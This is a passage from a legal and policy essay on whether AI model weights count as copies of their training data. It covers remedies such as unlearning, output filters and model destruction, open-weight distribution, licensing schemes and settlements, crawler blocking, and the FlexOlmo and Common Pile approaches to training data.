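The reply works better for privacy than for copyright. If a model no longer connects a diagnosis with a particular person, that person has most of what data protection law is meant to provide. But changing the names in *Harry Potter* would leave in place nearly all of Rowling's expression, which is what copyright protects.

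### Which method would satisfy which court

The table shows whether each method would be enough for an owner who wants her work out of a model:

| Method | If the weights copy only memorized works | If the weights derive from every work | If only outputs matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the work | Yes, if no other copies are in the data | Yes, for that owner | Usually |
| Approximate unlearning | Only if the text stays out of reach | No | Yes, if the outputs stop |
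| Output filter | No | No | Yes, while it works |

If a court finds that the weights are a copy, approximate unlearning is the difficult case. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, which depends on how easily someone can extract the work, unlearning could turn a copy into a non-copy without removing every trace of the work. But the developer would have to test the model after compression, since an ordinary user may compress it. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading, any method of reconstruction counts, so the developer would also have to worry about retraining attacks and methods that nobody has invented yet.

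If the weights derive from everything in the training data, approximate unlearning can't help, because the adjusted weights still started from weights trained on the book. The developer would need a licence or a new model. Even a new model would satisfy only the copyright owner who complained, and the next owner could demand another. The FTC's wording leads to the same result, because a model that Everalbum had adjusted to forget its customers' faces would still be one it developed "in part" with their photos.

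Retraining can also fail if the developer is careless about the new data. Many developers train models partly on text that older models generated. If the old model had memorized a novel, the text it generated could include passages from that novel, which could then end up in the new training data.

If only the outputs matter, a filter should usually be enough. A court might still want evidence that it works, such as the results of attempts to get around it. The developer would also have to keep the filter running for as long as the model is offered, whereas retraining only has to be done once.

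### Proportionality

If a court found that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, it could order Meta to destroy the model. That would also destroy the product of all the other training data. A novel of 120,000 tokens would be about eight billionths of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for its Llama 3 models.

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. He thinks the approach was reasonable in the cases so far. Everalbum's facial recognition, for instance, depended heavily on its customers' photos. He worries more about private lawsuits over large models, where the threat of deletion could turn a modest claim into one that endangers the whole company. His earlier paper, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), argued that deletion would probably be disproportionate in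 the *Times*'s case against OpenAI.

He would keep it but have courts consider how culpable the developer was, how the harms to each side and to third parties compare, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. US judges already ask similar questions before granting an injunction.

Rowling's case for destroying the model is stronger because Meta knowingly took books from pirate libraries and its model reproduces nearly all of hers. But destruction would also affect the many people and businesses who use Llama for things that have nothing to do with *Harry Potter*, while damages would compensate her for lost sales without affecting them. Kadrey would have a much weaker case for destruction, since there is little sign of his novel in the weights.

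The main argument for destroying models is deterrence, since a company that risks only a payment may decide to train first and pay later. Lemley and Cooper, however, see good reasons for courts not to destroy models, even though plaintiffs have often asked for it. But The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) points out that if judges decide a model contains a copy of a book, plaintiffs could seek the model's destruction, and companies might then have to retrain from scratch on licensed material.

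A court could also give the developer time to comply, though the Munich court refused to do so for OpenAI. Large developers replace their models often, so an order to leave a book out of the next model's training data and retire the current model within a year would cost far less than immediate destruction.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

A court order can stop Meta from distributing Llama 3.1 70B, but it can't retrieve the copies on other people's computers. A US injunction generally binds only the parties and those acting together with them. Rowling would have to sue the other users separately, if she could find them. Those users may be infringing too if the weights contain her book, but most of them probably aren't if only outputs can infringe.

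The GDPR partly addresses this problem. A company that has made personal data public and then has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data about the erasure request. Meta could post a notice or write to the developers it knows about, but it would miss anyone who got the file from somebody else.

Filters don't solve the problem either. Bogen and colleagues note that each developer who builds on an open-weight model would have to add its own filter.

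Meta could publish a corrected version of Llama, but nobody would have to switch to it, and releasing it could make things worse. Hutson and colleagues cite research showing that differences between the original model and the unlearned one can leak information about the deleted data. Anyone who kept the old weights could compare them with the new ones, so a person's request that Meta remove her phone number might help an attacker find it.

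Publishers of open weights therefore have the strongest reason to deal with memorization before release. Deduplicating the training data and testing for the works the model is most likely to have memorized will protect every copy people download.

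## Whether data holders would contribute to safer models

A developer can deduplicate its training data and test for memorized works without anyone's permission, but it needs a hospital's agreement to improve a medical model with that hospital's records. The hospital's decision may depend partly on how much control it would have over the trained weights.

### Which improvements depend on data holders

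"Safer" could mean that a model memorizes less private or protected material, that its developer has documented its sources, that it has not learned hazardous content, or that it gives better answers in fields such as medicine because experts supplied the data. Data holders matter much more for some of these than for others.

Reducing memorization is mainly the developer's job. Data holders can tell developers which texts to look for, but a novelist's consent to training does not reduce how much of the novel a model memorizes.

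Documenting training data needs some cooperation from data holders, because often only a text's owner can confirm that its licence is genuine. A developer can record where it downloaded a text, but it often can't tell who owns it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes "license laundering", where someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to give.

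Developers can remove hazardous content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, from training data with almost no cooperation from copyright owners, because copyright never requires a developer to train on anything. Experts could help identify the material without owning it.

Access to expert data depends most on its holders. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals and financial firms hold valuable data that they can't share because of privacy law, rules on where data may be stored, and intellectual property. A blood test result is a fact, so copyright doesn't protect it. A ruling that weights never infringe copyright would therefore do little to make patient records available, though it might affect a publisher of medical textbooks.

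### How stronger rights could bring data in or keep it out

Stronger rights might encourage data holders to contribute by protecting them after they hand over their data. Suppose a medical publisher licenses its textbooks to a developer, and the weights later leak or the developer sells them. The publisher's contract binds only the developer, but if the weights legally contain the textbooks, the publisher also has a claim against whoever ends up with the weights. It might then be more willing to supply clean, up-to-date text, and it could ask for payment, tests for memorization, or limits on what the model may quote.

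The argument that stronger rights would keep data out of training is based on the cost of getting permission. Lemley and Cooper consider it infeasible to license all training content. They cite the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who argues that each book's contribution to a model's value is so small and uncertain that negotiation costs would make licensing infeasible.

Vetoes make this worse. Suppose a developer needs all of 1,000 holders to agree, and each agrees with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they all do is

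0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004 percent.

Even if each agrees with probability 0.999, the chance is only about 37 percent.

A holder may also refuse just to get a better price. Once the developer has spent money on training, anyone who can block the model can demand far more than their work contributed. Economists call this hold-up. If each of the 1,000 holders asks for 1 percent of the model's profit, their demands add up to ten times the profit.

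The 0.004 percent figure applies only if every holder has a veto. Before training, the developer can usually leave out the ten or so who refuse and use the works of the other 990. Every holder would have a veto over the finished model if the law treated weights as derived from every work in the training data. If the law counted only memorized works, far fewer holders would have a veto, but the developer might not know who they are. The calculation is therefore a good argument against treating weights as derived from every training work, but a much weaker one against requiring permission before training.

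### Ways to arrange permission

The law could let each owner decide whether to permit training, let a collecting society license many works together, allow training without permission but require developers to pay, or make developers liable only for what their models output.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who sets the price | Likely effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Each owner | Owner and developer | Can bring in private data, but omits owners who are hard to find |
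| Collective licensing | The society, and owners who stay outside it | Society and developer, or a tribunal | Brings in many published works with one contract |
| Statutory remuneration | Nobody | Legislature or tribunal | Keeps published works available, but doesn't bring in private data |
| Liability for outputs only | Nobody, as far as training is concerned | Nobody, unless the developer needs access | Keeps published works available, but private data needs a contract |

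Collective licensing helps most with the cost of negotiating. According to *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA has more than 100,000 members, who are composers, lyricists and publishers. It also represents over two million rights owners worldwide. Under GEMA's AI licence model, published in 2024, a developer would pay 30 percent of its net income from the service, plus a share of what people later earn from the generated music. One contract would replace many, but the rate could be a problem. If the owners of the recordings asked for the same share, the developer would owe 60 percent of the income before paying for its computers. A collecting society also can't make a developer negotiate. GEMA says Suno did not respond to its repeated requests to license the works.

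Statutory remuneration has a precedent in the rules Congress set when it brought piano rolls under copyright in 1909. Once a song's copyright owner had allowed one mechanical recording of it, other manufacturers could reproduce the song without the owner's consent if they paid the owner two cents a copy.

A similar scheme for AI might pay individual authors very little. A novel may make up about eight billionths of Llama 3's training data, so a $1 billion fund divided among authors by the length of their work would pay the novelist about $8. A fund could pay more for works that are widely read or that a model has memorized, but someone would have to measure readership and memorization.

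Statutory remuneration and a rule about outputs both let a developer use data it can already get, but neither gives a hospital a reason to open its archive. If expert data would make models safer, the developer will have to negotiate for it under any of the four arrangements, and the main question is whether the holder trusts the terms.

### What developers have paid

The largest payment so far is the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which received final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that the per-book amount is four times the $750 minimum US law sets for ordinary infringement.

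The amount per book depends on how many owners claim. According to the Authors Guild, each book would have received around $4,876 if claims had stopped at 264,809 books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3 percent, whereas participation in class actions averages below 10 percent by some estimates. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the lawyers' fees at about $101.5 million. That leaves nearly $3,200 per claimed book before administrative costs.

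The settlement is some evidence that rights holders can be found. The administrator reached them for 99.5 percent of the listed books, and the lawyers' fees come to about $230 per claimed book. But the administrator had a fixed list of books, help from more than 170 publishers, and a large sum to offer. A developer looking for the rights holders of two billion web pages has none of these advantages.

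The $3,000 is also a poor estimate of what authors would charge for consent. The judge had already ruled that training was fair use, so Anthropic was paying to settle claims over its pirated library. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as material for training Claude, but Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The authors gave up only claims about copying up to 25 August 2025, and they can still sue over outputs and later conduct. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and the settlement gave it no licence to train on the books.

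The fees in licences with news publishers are closer to a market price. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) discusses a list of deals kept by the media analyst Rob Kelly. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth $250 million over five years. Kelly estimates that training is now the emphasis in 40 to 50 percent of deals, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. More of the money now pays for chatbots to retrieve articles when users ask questions.

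A publisher has a strong position in that market whether or not weights are derivative works, because a model's weights don't contain news published after it was trained. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether the product credits them. An article used only to check a fact may earn less than one the product displays.

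Deals continue even where courts have favoured developers. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had relied on fair use for its training, paid the Associated Press in November 2026. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement the same month. Publishers are also organizing. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts more than 40 new members of SPUR, which sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news.

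Suno is the clearest example of legal pressure changing a model. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) reports that the company trained its new models from scratch on data licensed from Warner Music, BMG and Believe, and on records of which songs its users preferred. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno retired its older models, as it had agreed to do in its November 2025 settlement with Warner.

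Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Suno's new models contain none of their data. The music publisher Round Hill, which is seeking damages that could reach $1 billion, does not intend to settle. A developer can therefore release a licensed model even when large owners refuse to license their works, as long as it doesn't need those works.

It's less clear that the new Suno models are safer. Suno says their sources are better documented, but a model can memorize a licensed song as easily as an unlicensed one. The pressure on Suno also didn't depend on any theory about weights. The record companies sued over copying for training, and Warner settled eight months before the Munich court ruled on what Suno's model contained.

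### What website blocking shows

Many website owners have tried to keep AI companies out, usually through their sites' robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined these files in *Is Misinformation More Open?* and found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Among sites known for misinformation, the share was 9.1 percent.

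Blocking is less common on the web as a whole. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that about a tenth of the million most visited sites and a quarter of the top thousand blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among news outlets, 55 percent of those with a good record on facts blocked it, compared with 3.7 percent of those with a poor record.

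If crawlers obey these files, as the largest companies' crawlers generally do, models may learn less from careful reporting and more from unreliable sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared releases of FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, and found that the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025. But more than half of that period came before OpenAI announced its crawler in August 2023, so blocking may explain only part of the fall.

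Their results for educational text are more reassuring. In a collection of educational web pages, more than 20 percent of the text gathered before 2024 came from sites that now block the crawler used to gather it. Yet the share of FineWeb that a language model rated as educational grew from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. The rating measures how instructive a page seems, not whether it is true.

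Some data holders block AI crawlers to gain bargaining power. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed crawlers from OpenAI, with which they have licences, but blocked those of its competitors. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research that found that blocking surged early and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

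None of this shows how owners respond to the legal status of weights. The rise from 23 to 60 percent ended before the first courts ruled on that question in November 2025. The courts in Munich and London reached different results, so a study could now compare German and British publishers, but none seems to exist. The link from blocking to safety is also weak. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a test in which 28 percent of chatbots' answers to prompts about known false claims contained false information, but acknowledge that the influence of individual sources is difficult to isolate.

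### Data that holders can withdraw

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, tries to make contribution less risky by letting holders keep their data. A hospital could take part as follows:

1. The developer trains a model on public data and gives the hospital a copy.
2. The hospital adds a module to the copy and trains it on its own records, on its own computers. The public part stays frozen, so that modules from different holders will work together later.
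3. The hospital sends back the module but not the records.
4. The developer combines the modules. For each token, a component called a router decides which of them to use.
5. If the hospital withdraws, the developer removes its module, without any retraining or unlearning.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 sets of tasks, the combined model scored on average a relative 41 percent higher than the public model, and 10.1 percent higher than separately trained models merged by earlier methods. The design could also help with hazardous content. A researcher who needs to detect abusive language could switch on a module trained on it, while the module stays off in a public chatbot.

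These results show that the method works technically, but not that hospitals would join. The researchers assembled the datasets, some from public sources, to stand in for closed ones. They also kept the datasets separate from each other and from the public data. But a newspaper's articles usually have copies elsewhere on the web, so removing its module might leave some of its text in the public part.

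Even if the hospital keeps its records on site, the module may memorize patients' details. The hospital can add a mathematical form of privacy protection during training, but the method doesn't require it. If the hospital later withdraws, a developer that runs the model only on its own servers can delete the module, but if the developer has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep using it. A right over copies in the weights would help the hospital little, since patient data is mostly factual. The hospital would need privacy law or a contract that forbids publication.

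### Data that anyone may use

The Common Pile needed no negotiation with data holders because it contains only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released under open licences. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They trained two models on this text, each with seven billion weights, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computation.

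Developers can therefore train a useful model without asking for new permission. But the Llama models in the comparison date from 2023, and the experiment doesn't show that open text would be enough for a leading model in 2026. A collection whose books are mostly out of copyright or academic may also be a poor source of recent fiction.

To avoid laundered licences, the project team rejected several existing datasets, picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, and verified the thousand websites that supplied the most text. Some uncertainty remains, because an openly licensed document can quote a protected one, and an author who chose an open licence years ago may never have thought about AI.

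It is encouraging for medical models that the Common Pile includes openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical research. Much scholarly text is open because funders and universities require it. A public body that wants better medical models could extend these requirements, which might achieve more than changing the copyright status of weights. Such a requirement wouldn't work for patient records, which nobody should publish.

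### Effects on open-weight developers

If a model legally counts as a copy of any work that people can easily extract from it, its developer has a good reason to deduplicate its training data. The same rule makes publishing the weights riskier, since every download makes another copy.

*the rare bug is an existential threat* (2025) quotes an estimate of that risk from the first version of Cooper and colleagues' book study. They suppose that a model contains infringing copies of 3 percent of the books in Books3, and that a court awards $150,000 per book, the maximum for wilful infringement. Books3 has nearly 200,000 books, so the total would be close to $900 million.

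At the statutory minimum of $750 per book, the same 6,000 or so books would cost about $4.5 million. US law sets these awards per work, so they wouldn't multiply with each download, though a million downloads could lead a court to choose a higher figure. Downloads could also increase an award based on the owners' actual losses. The 3 percent is also an assumption, and testing has found little memorization of most books. Still, a small laboratory or university that can't predict whether it would owe $4.5 million or $900 million may decide not to publish.

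Whether that would make AI safer is unclear. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but outsiders can also examine it much more closely. Researchers could measure in detail how much of *Harry Potter* Llama 3.1 70B had memorized because they had the weights and could read off the probability of every token. A rule that makes publishing weights riskier would leave the public knowing less about what models memorize.

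### Effects on testing

Developers may also hesitate to test their own models for memorised works. A company that finds a novel in its weights has created evidence for the novelist, and if it releases the model anyway, a US court is more likely to call the infringement wilful. The Munich court relied on similar knowledge when it found OpenAI negligent. A developer that doesn't test can still be liable, because US copyright law doesn't require an intention to infringe, but it can owe less in damages.

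*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging the training choices instead. It defines fair learning as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". An author would first show that the developer copied her work for training. The developer would then have to show that its choices did not contribute substantially to memorization. If it made a reasonable case, the author would have to identify a specific choice that did contribute substantially. A court could also draw an adverse inference about any choice the developer refused to disclose.

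This reverses the incentive, because a developer that had never tested its model would have nothing to offer in its defence, while one with good records could often win. A bad test result would still hurt a developer's case, so the proposal might work better if the law also protected developers who promptly fixed the problems they found.

Wei and colleagues tested their approach on Pythia, an open-weight model whose developers had repeated text from the better sources up to three times. The developers had also randomly held out some documents from each source from training. For each source, the researchers compared how well the model predicted up to 1,000 training documents and up to 1,000 held-out ones. Because the split was random, a large difference would have shown that training on a document, repeated as often as the developers chose, caused the model to memorize it. The differences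 were small, so a court could have excused the developers' choice to repeat text. But the result is weak evidence about how much a model would memorize a novel that appears in the data dozens of times.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the developers had left out an entire source. Retraining the model would have been too expensive, so they based the estimate on how much similar text the other sources contained. Leaving out the collections of court opinions and medical papers seemed to matter most. This evidence is much weaker because it rests on a correlation across just 22 sources. Wei and colleagues recommend using it mainly to choose which experiments to run.

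The fair learning proposal leaves courts to decide how much memorization is too much, and compared with what. Larger models generally memorize more, so a judge would have to decide whether building a large model is itself an unfair choice. But the proposal would at least require an explanation from the developer, who is best able to give one. Nobody outside Meta knows why Llama 3.1 70B memorized so much more than Llama 1 65B, and Meta would have to explain it.
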